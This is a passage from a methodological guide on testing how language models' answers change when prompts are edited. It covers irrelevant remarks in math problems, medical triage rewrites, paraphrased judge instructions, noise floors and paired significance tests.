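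An experimenter can avoid most of this dispute by choosing new numbers that have as many digits as the old ones and require as many carries. Each question can also have a matched control that contains only the calculation, such as "What is 7 × 4 + 10?". If a model fails the word problem but gets the calculation right, arithmetic is unlikely to be the cause. Ivanova and her co-authors suggest giving models a calculator, which removes most of the problem.

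Harder arithmetic cannot explain the results for the added remarks. The drop on GSM-NoOp was statistically significant for all 25 models, and any of them can subtract 5 from 88.

### An added remark can look relevant

People usually mention a fact because it matters, and schoolbook problems follow this convention strictly. A solver who reads that five kiwis were smaller than average may wonder why the writer mentioned it, especially because the remark follows the word "but". Subtracting the five is still a mistake, since smaller kiwis count toward the total. Other remarks in GSM-NoOp are harder to dismiss. One question asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, but the remark is phrased as a condition on the question, and a reader could well conclude that only the items kept should count.

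Another question asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is \$291, but o1-preview answered \$261.90, which is last year's price. This mistake is harder to excuse because the question includes the word "now".

Perceived relevance doesn't seem to explain the whole drop in accuracy. If it did, telling a model that some information is irrelevant should remove most of the drop. When Shi and colleagues added the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to GSM-IC prompts, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, which recovers about a quarter of the loss. Accuracy was also lower with off-topic sentences, even though hardly anyone would think, for example, that a neighbour's shoe size affects the price of a fairground ride. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two small models eight solved questions in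 which the solution ignored the remark. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Those models seem to have had trouble with extra information even when the prompt showed that it could be ignored.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, retested the benchmark on frontier models and removed the questions in which the remark might affect the calculation. The drop then became much smaller, and the post concludes that it was reasonable for the models to use the extra information. This seems the more likely explanation for current models, but removing questions is a fair test only if the person removing them does not know which ones the models got wrong. Otherwise, it is easy to find an excuse for each failure.

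Sorting the remarks before running any model is safer. Several people can solve each edited question, and if some of them use the remark, the question belongs in a separate group. Remarks also cause less confusion in a sentence of their own, without words such as "but" or "assuming" that tie them to the calculation. Problems can also be generated from a structure that determines what is relevant. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds problems from graphs of connected quantities and adds distracting quantities in a controlled way. The distractors still affected both the steps the tested models chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic. A graph can guarantee that a quantity is not needed for the answer, but the text may still suggest that it is.

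### Change one feature or many

All the comparisons so far change one feature and hold the rest fixed, so when the answer changes, the experimenter knows which edit to examine. But the result may hold only for the starting prompt. For example, a new numbering style might have no effect when the options are on separate lines but cause errors when they run together.

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five features of multiple-choice prompts together: the numbering of the options (6 styles), the separator between them (7), their order (6), the wording of the instructions (13), and whether the prompt contained worked examples (2 settings). This gave 6,552 possible prompts for every question. The dataset contains about 250 million answers from small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

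On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's accuracy ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. One of the answer orders always put the correct answer first, so a model that tends to choose the first option could produce much of this range even if nothing else in the prompt affected it. To isolate a single feature, Habba and colleagues averaged accuracy over all settings of the other four. The effects were then much smaller. For example, Mistral 7B's accuracy differed by 8 points between the best and worst wording.

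Joint variation also helps separate difficulty from sensitivity. The models failed some questions under every prompt and passed others under every prompt, and neither group adds to prompt sensitivity. Worked examples reduced the variation in most datasets but did not remove it.

Few experimenters can run 6,552 prompts per question, and they rarely need to. Changing one feature at a time would take 30 prompts, the original and 29 variants. Thirty random combinations use the same number of prompts and give more information about each feature on average, because every numbering style appears about five times, each time combined with different versions of the other features. Hergert and colleagues could test a complete grid only because their questions were so short, and it still took 8.7 million prompts per model. They found that the most influential feature differed between models, and that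 some models did better when the set came before the question while others did better when it came after.

Random combinations work well for estimating how much a model's accuracy varies over reasonable prompts. They are less useful for explaining a particular error, because two randomly chosen prompts usually differ in several ways. An experimenter who finds an error in a random combination can undo the changes one at a time until the model answers correctly again.

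## Check that each edit changed only what was intended

Suppose an editor makes the courier problem more conversational and writes that Mara sends "six or so" parcels. A model replies "about \$34, depending on the number of parcels". A scoring program that accepts only \$34 marks this as an error, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that a casual tone confuses the model. The model's reply was right, because the rewrite made the number of parcels uncertain.

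Five checks can catch such mistakes before anyone blames a model. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Check | On the courier problem | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recompute the answer | Turn the edited text into a sum and solve it | Works only if the answer can be calculated |
| Have people answer both versions | Give each version to a different group | People disagree about hard cases |
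| Have people judge equivalence | Ask whether both versions pose the same problem | Readers can overlook a small but important change |
| Ask a separate model | Have it list the facts in each version | It may make the same mistakes as the tested model |
| Measure text similarity | Calculate how close the two texts are | One decisive word barely affects the score |

Recomputing has to start from the edited text, because a stored answer key stays at \$34 whatever the rewrite did.

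Having readers answer both versions is a better test than asking them whether the versions are equivalent, because two texts can differ in meaning and still have the same answer, as the remark about blue parcels shows. Each version needs its own readers, since someone who has solved the original may repeat the same answer. When an edit changes task-necessary information, readers can also say which way the answer should move.

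### How a rewriting model altered patients' messages

No formula gives the answer in medical triage, which means deciding what care a patient needs and how soon, so experimenters depend on people with medical training. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected their answers for 800 texts based on 200 cases. The cases were messages from cancer patients with a summary of their records, health questions from Reddit, and exam-style case descriptions.

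Llama 3 8B edited the messages and forum posts. It swapped or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the text in an "uncertain" or "colorful" style. For the exam-style cases, two copies of GPT-4 played a doctor and a patient, and GPT-4 then summarized the patient's replies.

The instructions for the uncertain style called for hedges such as "maybe", but the rewriter often made other changes too. In one message, a woman having chemotherapy says she felt lightheaded and almost passed out when she got up. In the uncertain version, she is no longer sure that she almost passed out, suggests low blood pressure as the cause, and asks whether to drink some water. In the colorful version, she asks whether she should go to the emergency room. A doctor could reasonably respond to any of these changes. The uncertain forum posts were also about 60% longer than the originals, averaging 264 words instead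 of 164.

The summaries changed even more. One case describes a 45-year-old man with a rash on his face and gives the results of a physical examination. The summary leaves out his age and sex and presents the examination findings as things the patient reported. It also adds that he has no known allergies, which is not in the original.

Thirty-six medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about the texts: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, a referral or another medical resource. Three students read each text, and none saw two versions of the same case. When gender or style changed, the students' answers varied less than those of the four models tested. When a summary replaced the original case, the students recommended self-management over 30% more often and medical resources about 20% less often,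 while the models' average recommendations barely changed.

Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have hidden relevant details, or that models read machine-written text better than people do. If details were missing, the students were right to change their answers, and the models' answers may have stayed stable because the models failed to respond to the loss. Either way, the change in the students' answers suggested that the summaries might not be equivalent to the originals.

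### Keep only the cases with an unchanged verdict

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same research group, used experienced physicians and gentler edits. It drew 1,954 cases from four sources: Reddit posts, messages from cancer patients, short scenarios about how a new finding affects a decision, and questions from licensing exams and dermatology. The edited versions brought the total to 6,232 texts.

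GPT-4o wrote the edits, which swapped or removed the patient's gender or made the patient sound more emphatic or more hesitant. The instructions allowed at most one or two added intensifiers or hedges per sentence. Only the Reddit posts and the cancer messages received tone edits, because only they contain patients' own words. Before the gender edits, a keyword search removed cases that mentioned sex-specific conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease. This search cannot catch conditions that are merely more common in one sex.

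Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience answered the three triage questions for 2,454 of the texts. Three physicians read each text, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. Their majority verdict on each case's original text served as the correct answer. Each of the five models answered three times, and its most common answer counted as its response.

On the original texts, GPT-4o answered correctly 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. The emphatic tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, by 15.9 points. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

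Some of these drops might have occurred because models responded correctly to changed content. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same for the original and the rewrite. They applied this rule to each question separately and recalculated every model's baseline on the remaining cases. The rule removed 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the edit. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the four edits, in percentage points.

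| | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell most with the hesitant tone, on the question of whether the patient should see a clinician. It dropped from 96.0% to 86.6% over the 202 remaining cases.

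The physicians' accuracy is stable in this table mostly because of how the cases were selected. The rule keeps a case only if most physicians gave the same verdict on both versions, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen much. The models' losses in accuracy are better compared with the change expected from random variation.

For the same question and tone, there were 223 cases before the rule removed 21. The published percentages imply that, across all 223, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' original verdict in 211 cases before the rewrite and 182 afterwards. The removed cases account for 10 of that net loss of 29. The physicians' majority verdict had switched in all 21, and GPT-4o's answer to the rewritten text matched the new verdict in 14. Without the filter, those 14 answers would count as errors. The rewrites may have changed something medically important, or these may have been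 borderline cases in which any small change could alter the answers of both physicians and models.

Some rewrites that passed the filter also changed the meaning slightly. One cancer patient had had trouble and pain swallowing for a week. In the hesitant version, the patient mentioned "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect of treatment, which makes the problem sound a little milder. The physicians recommended a visit and further medical resources for both versions, but four of the five models recommended neither after the rewrite. If the physicians were right, the correct answer stayed the same, so the slight change in meaning does not justify the models' answers.

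### What the filter can miss or distort

A majority verdict can hide a change in how many physicians agree with it. Suppose 90% of physicians would recommend a visit after reading the original message, but only 70% after reading the rewrite. Two three-physician panels, one reading each version, would still reach the same majority verdict about 77% of the time. Most such cases would therefore pass the filter, and a model that became less certain after the rewrite would look unreasonable, even though the drop in certainty might be justified, since a patient's tone can be evidence about their condition.

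The filter also tends to remove difficult cases. If 60% of physicians would recommend a visit whichever version they read, two separate panels would reach different verdicts about 46% of the time, and the filter would remove those cases even though the edit had no effect.

The benchmark shows signs of this. The filter removed 59 of the 223 cases with an emphatic tone on the question of whether patients could manage at home, where physicians disagreed most. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original texts was 85.2% over all 223 cases but 93.9% over those that remained.

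Gourabathina and colleagues call the remaining drop a conservative lower bound on the models' sensitivity to surface features. That holds only if the filter removed every rewrite that changed the content, and they concede elsewhere that an unchanged verdict does not prove equivalence. Any content-changing rewrites that remain could inflate the estimate. Losing the difficult cases probably biases it downwards, because models may be least stable where the answer is least clear. The relative size of these two biases is unknown.

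An experimenter can reduce the problem by reporting results with and without the filter and publishing the individual votes. They can also give some unedited texts to a second panel to measure how often the verdict changes when the text stays the same.

### Why similarity scores are weak evidence

Many experimenters cannot afford to have physicians check their edits, so they use an automatic similarity score. A program converts the original and edited texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how close the two lists are. The score reflects the text as a whole, so a single important word has little influence on it. Replacing "are blue" with "travel free" in the courier problem would probably lower the score very little, even though it changes the answer.

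In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied paraphrases that had passed such a test. The paraphrased texts were instructions for grading text, such as deciding whether a reply in a conversation was understandable. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote four paraphrases of each instruction, and people reviewed them. The similarity scores averaged 0.93, well above the 0.80 that researchers often treat as high. Five models then graded the same material using the original instructions and all four paraphrases.

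They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance among several sets of answers. Cohen's kappa does much the same for two sets. Both have the form

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two judges each answer "yes" to a random 90% of questions, they will agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

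Kappa was 0.89 when the models received an identical prompt five times and 0.24 when they received the five paraphrases. The same paper's breakdown by model and grading task gives a higher average of 0.40 for the paraphrases, which is still far below 0.89. Kappa can also be low when answers rarely differ, because chance agreement is high if almost every answer is "yes". On the yes-or-no tasks, kappa was about 0.21, but the original prompt gave the most common of the five answers in 94.7% of cases.

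The similarity scores did not predict which paraphrases would produce matching grades. Their correlation with agreement was −0.11, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. All the scores lay between 0.92 and 0.95, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation unlikely. Even so, the scores would have given an experimenter almost no help in choosing between these paraphrases.

Subasic and colleagues also had three models rate how similar the prompts were, and the average ratings ranged from 79% to 84%. Two of these models, GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, were also among the five being tested. A difference that doesn't affect a model's similarity rating might still affect its grading, so a model outside the experiment would have been a better check.

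### Did the models fail, or the paraphrases?

The paraphrases may not all have asked for the same judgment, so the fall in kappa may not be due only to the models' sensitivity to wording. One version asked whether a reply was understandable, and another asked whether it was clear and easy to comprehend. A dense paragraph can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, and Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that the longer wording may raise the standard for a "yes". When people rated whether pairs of prompts required the same task, the average was 76 out of 100, so some pairs may have required different tasks.

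The results also varied with how precisely the task was defined. Average kappa was 0.69 when models judged whether an answer followed from the evidence provided, but 0.28 when they graded open-ended replies. A vague criterion depends more on the prompt's wording, so a paraphrase is more likely to change it. But a vague criterion could also make a model's judgments less stable even when the paraphrase keeps the same meaning.

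Two findings suggest that the models were partly responsible for the low agreement. Ten human annotators who followed the same paraphrased instructions had a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.24 for the models. The human figure had been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the two may not be directly comparable. An earlier study that reworded instructions for human annotators found a much smaller fall, from 0.81 to 0.72.

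The models also differed greatly under the same paraphrases. When they graded the correctness of answers, kappa was 0.85 for OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL. Changes in the paraphrases' meaning cannot explain this gap alone, although a model that ignored genuine differences in wording would also have a high kappa.

The direction of the changes could help tell the explanations apart. If people and models both answered "yes" less often when a prompt asked for replies that were "easy to comprehend", the paraphrase probably raised the standard. If a model's answers moved in both directions while people's answers stayed the same, the model would more likely be the cause. On present evidence, both probably contributed, and the fall from 0.89 to 0.24 overstates the effect of wording alone.

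Whatever the cause, changing the prompt can affect comparisons between models. When Subasic and colleagues had a judge grade four models' answers to factual questions, the models' positions in the ranking changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. But on one set of conversations, the order never changed.

### Compare two rewritten texts

A rewriting model can make unintended changes even when it preserves the meaning, such as correcting spelling or grammar. Comparing a person's original text with the rewrite then measures the combined effect of the intended edit and these corrections.

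In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy for reward models, which are programs that score the quality of a response. They rewrite the text a second time to reverse the intended change, then compare the two rewrites instead of comparing the original with the first rewrite. If both rewrites contain the same tidying, its effect cancels out.

They tested this on film reviews by checking whether beginning with a vowel affected a review's score, which it should not. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to switch its first letter from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, without being asked. One review with typos scored −7.6, its rewrite beginning with a consonant scored −5.6, and a second rewrite that restored the initial vowel also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the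 first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero.

Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as the proportion of misspelled words increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. A second experiment tested whether a review's length affected a program that detects sentiment. Both methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate shifted as length became more strongly associated with positive reviews. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about \$60.

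In a triage test, the experimenter could have a model rewrite a patient's message in a hesitant tone, then rewrite the result in a plain tone. The models under test would answer these two rewrites instead of the patient's original and the hesitant version. Any spelling corrected in the first rewrite would then be corrected in both texts.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates of the average effect under two assumptions. The first is that the side changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model that lengthens a message when it adds hesitation and shortens it when it removes hesitation breaks this assumption. The second is that the effect of the side changes on the score adds to the effect of the feature under study. This is less plausible for right-or-wrong answers, because corrected spelling might matter only when the tone has already made the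 model's answer uncertain.

The second rewrite also cannot restore information that the first one dropped, such as the fact that a patient almost passed out. The two texts still make a fair comparison of tone, but neither describes the original patient accurately, so the experimenter still has to check both against the list of facts a solver needs.

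## Rule out random variation and scoring errors

Two prompts that pose the same problem can receive different scores for reasons unrelated to the edit. The model may have picked different words at random, or the scoring program may have rejected a correct reply. An experimenter should estimate the size of both effects before attributing a difference in scores to the edit.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

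Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each next word. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely word, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same answer, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. At higher temperatures, a single randomly picked word early in a solution can change the result.

Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Companies that run models usually process many users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how a prompt may therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on which other prompts arrive with it. If two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the software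 picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these differences hardly affect probabilities close to 0 or 1 but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Changing only the software that runs the model can also shift benchmark scores, by up to 16.6 points in a study cited by *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may also update a model without changing its name. An experimenter who runs the original prompts on Monday and the edited ones on Friday could mistake such an update for an effect of the edit. Alternating between original and edited prompts, with the same service and settings, reduces this risk.

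### Compare the prompt with itself

The noise floor is the apparent sensitivity that repeated sampling would produce even if the edit had no effect. An experimenter can estimate it by collecting two sets of answers to the original prompt and calculating the same measure between them as in the real comparison. Each set needs as many samples as each prompt gets in the real comparison.

Suppose a model solves the courier problem half the time, and the experimenter samples each version 20 times. One version might get 12 correct answers and the other 9, a difference of 15 points, by chance alone. If the true accuracy is $p$ and each version has $n$ samples, the expected absolute difference is approximately

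$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 20$, this comes to about 12.6 points even when there is no real effect. The floor is about 5 points for a model that is right 95% of the time and zero for one that is always right, so it has to be estimated separately for each model and set of questions. Halving the floor takes four times as many samples.

Random differences largely cancel out in an overall average because accuracy rises by chance on some questions and falls on others. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, its overall accuracy would typically differ by only about 0.6 points between two identical runs of 20 samples per question, but the average absolute difference per question would be 12.6 points. Any measure that ignores the direction of change therefore needs a noise floor.

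### Meaningless text before a question

Zhang and colleagues used such a measure in their study of meaningless text. They generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, filtered out recognizable English words, and joined randomly chosen strings into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). They placed these contexts before 190 questions from GPQA and 500 each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, and SimpleQA. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, while the other two benchmarks have open-ended questions.

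Eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten contexts, giving 20 answers per question in each condition. The models ran without a separate reasoning stage, or at the lowest reasoning setting if that stage could not be switched off.

Let $s_{i0}$ be a model's accuracy on question $i$ without added text and $s_{ij}$ its accuracy with context $j$. With $M$ contexts, the average change for that question is

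$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

Instability (INS) is the average size of this change over all $N$ questions, whatever its direction:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

If accuracy rises from 50% to 90% on one question and falls from 90% to 50% on another, the average accuracy stays the same but the instability is 40 points.

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss on the worst-affected 10% of questions. If $m$ is the number of questions in that group and $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the most negative change, then

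$$\text{WTD} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Both measures would usually be positive even if the added text did nothing, because INS discards the direction of random differences and WTD picks out the questions with the unluckiest samples. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor with a bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from data already collected. Using only the answers given without added text, they drew one group to represent the baseline and ten to represent the contexts, then calculated both measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted each measure's average from its observed value.

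The table shows part of the results for GPQA, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Observed INS | Noise floor | Adjusted INS | Adjusted WTD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.4 | −0.8 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

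Noise accounts for nearly half of gpt-5.5's observed instability and about four-fifths of gpt-oss-120b's. After correcting for noise, gpt-5.5's instability was highest on GPQA, at 4.9 points, although its average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the largest adjusted instability, 13.6 points, but it is a weaker example of a hidden effect because its average accuracy rose by 8.5 points, which an ordinary comparison would have revealed. A clearer example is gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, where average accuracy did not change but the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 19.7 points after the correction.

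Subtracting the average noise floor probably understates the real effect. If added text truly lowers accuracy on a question by 50 points, the observed drop will vary randomly but average 50, so there is nothing to subtract. Zhang and colleagues also estimated WTD by using half the answers to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss. This estimate was higher than the bootstrap-adjusted figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. For gpt-5.5 on GPQA, the estimate was 15.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 24.4.

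They also split the answers randomly into two halves and calculated each question's change separately in each half. If the changes were pure noise, the two sets would be uncorrelated, but on MMLU-Pro their correlation averaged 0.73. The average correlation between different models was 0.00. The added text therefore had a real effect, but on different questions for each model, so a list of fragile questions compiled with one model is of little use for another.

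### Ambiguity, context length and reasoning effort

Badly written questions could have explained the instability, since a model might switch between two reasonable readings. Three models flagged questions that seemed ambiguous or underspecified, and 42% of the questions received at least one flag. The number of flags had almost no correlation with the size or direction of gpt-5.4's changes. This evidence depends on the flags being accurate, and Zhang and colleagues did not have people check them because the questions require specialist knowledge.

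The model's uncertainty was a better predictor. Added text tended to change gpt-5.4's answers more on questions it answered correctly only some of the time without that text. The correlation was 0.66 when Zhang and colleagues calculated uncertainty and change from the same answers, but only 0.21 when they used separate answers. Much of the apparent relationship arose because chance variation in the same answers affected both measurements.

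Even 10 tokens of meaningless text produced noticeable instability on MMLU-Pro. Longer text generally increased it, but the losses on gpt-5.5's worst-affected questions stopped growing after 100 tokens, while those of gpt-5.4 kept growing up to 10,000. Length also affected which questions changed. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only at 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with short added text may therefore miss the questions that fail in a long conversation.

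Both measures dropped sharply when gpt-5.4 went from no reasoning to low reasoning effort, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce WTD for gpt-5.4 or gpt-5.5. Asking gpt-4.1 to reason step by step lowered its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

Irrelevant text can also reduce how much a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed Shakespeare's plays before the problem. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from about 10,800 tokens per question to about 3,700, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. The same model lost only 2.1 points in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where it reasoned as little as possible. The loss may have been smaller because the model had little reasoning to cut, although the added text was also different. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reasoned somewhat less with the plays, but its accuracy stayed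 at 89.6%.

### Compare the edit with a paraphrase

Running the same prompt again shows whether an edit has an effect beyond random sampling, but not whether the intended feature caused it, because any rewording might have done the same. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

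They also re-examined MedPerturb's gender and style edits in 24 comparisons, covering four edits, three triage questions and two Llama models. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than repeated sampling of the same prompt. But in 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

The paraphrase is a matched control, so it has to change about as much text as the edit. The smaller Llama model changed its answer about self-management at home in 6% of cases when Yang, Levy and colleagues altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they altered 60%. Comparing a one-word edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the edit look harmless. To check that their method could detect a real effect, they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, far more often than after a paraphrase.

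An edit that has no more effect than a paraphrase may still reveal a fault. If the gender edit and the paraphrase are both harmless and each changes 14% of the answers, the model is sensitive to context, though not to gender in particular. The re-examination had only 100 cases, so it could have missed modest effects. Any paraphrase that altered a medical detail would also have made the comparison too strict.

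### Test whether one version does better

To find out whether one prompt version produces higher accuracy than another, an experimenter should compare the answers question by question. For example, if a model answers 500 questions once under each version, the experimenter should compare its two answers to each question.

| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right under A** | 370 | 30 |
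| **Wrong under A** | 12 | 88 |

Version A scores 80.0% and version B scores 76.4%. The 458 questions with the same result under both versions do not help to decide which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 42. If neither version were better, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour A or B, so the split should be close to 21 and 21. With $b$ questions right only under A and $c$ right only under B, the test statistic is

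$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-12)^2}{42} \approx 7.71$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.0055, the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither version were better. Many programs subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, because counts are whole numbers while the formula assumes a smooth curve. That lowers the statistic to 6.88 and raises the p-value to about 0.009. An exact calculation is safer when fewer than 25 questions have different results, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows this rule. The exact calculation treats each question with different results as a fair coin toss, and here it gives about 0.008.

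This difference would not have been statistically significant in an unpaired test. Scores of 80.0% and 76.4% on two separate groups of 500 questions give a p-value of about 0.17, because one group might have contained harder questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models and found that McNemar's test was a median of 2.15 times as efficient, so it would typically need fewer than half as many questions.

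McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between gains and losses. If 30 questions were right only under A and 30 only under B, the statistic would be zero even though 60 results had changed. The test would miss the kind of instability that Zhang and colleagues found in gpt-4.1. An experimenter needs McNemar's test to detect a change in accuracy and a noise-corrected measure such as INS to detect changes in individual answers.

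If a model answers each question 20 times, the answers should not count as 20 separate questions. The experimenter can average the answers to each question and test the differences between the averages. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much this helps when comparing two models on 164 programming problems, where accuracy is about 50%. With one answer per problem and no pairing, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing the models' results on each problem lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

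Rerunning a prompt measures only the random variation in answers to the existing questions, so averaging the runs doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Even a model that always gives the same answers might score differently on another 500 questions. A general claim about a model therefore also requires a test that accounts for this uncertainty, such as McNemar's test.

### Correct for many comparisons

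An experimenter who tests 20 harmless edits at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for 20 tests. The p-value of 0.0055 would then not be significant.

Holm's method gives the same protection but detects more real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It then compares the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and continues until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) made four paired comparisons between models, and this adjustment raised one p-value from 0.035 to 0.104. The number of tests should include every edit the experimenter tried, even those left out of the final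 report.

### Check whether the scoring program caused the difference

If one version of the courier problem leads a model to write "thirty-four", a program that searches for "34" will mark the correct answer wrong.

To measure how much such errors inflate prompt sensitivity, Hua and colleagues had seven models answer questions from six benchmarks at temperature zero, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Where a conventional scoring method existed, they compared it with a grading model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether a reply matched the known answer.

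The conventional method scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the option letters and ignored the written reply. This may work badly with some templates. One told the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, so the most likely first word was "I", and the letter probabilities at that point were weak evidence of the model's choice.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the grading model, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

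The improvement was smaller on GPQA, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 on GPQA when three proprietary models are included. If those models are clearly stronger than the others, including them makes the ranking look more stable without making any individual model less sensitive.

A grading model is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional program could recognize equivalent formulas, and the ranking correlation was 0.96 whether the program or a grading model scored the answers.

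Hua and colleagues also had three people check 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. They take this as evidence that templates have little effect, but it also means that 27% of the questions switched between right and wrong at least once. Each template could rarely change the result and still produce this figure. If each independently had a 2.6% chance of giving an unusual result on a question, about 27% of the questions would have at least one unusual result across the 12 templates. Hua and colleagues did not run the same template repeatedly, so we don't know how many of these changes come from rounding.

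### Check the grading model too

Subasic and colleagues found that grading models are themselves sensitive to the wording of their instructions, so using one could replace one source of error with another. This risk is smaller when the grader only has to compare a reply with a known answer, which leaves less room for interpretation than judging open-ended text. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the grader agreed closely with human annotators, with an overall kappa of 0.92. Kappa was only 0.67 for questions about stories, but agreement among the annotators was about as low on those, at 0.69.

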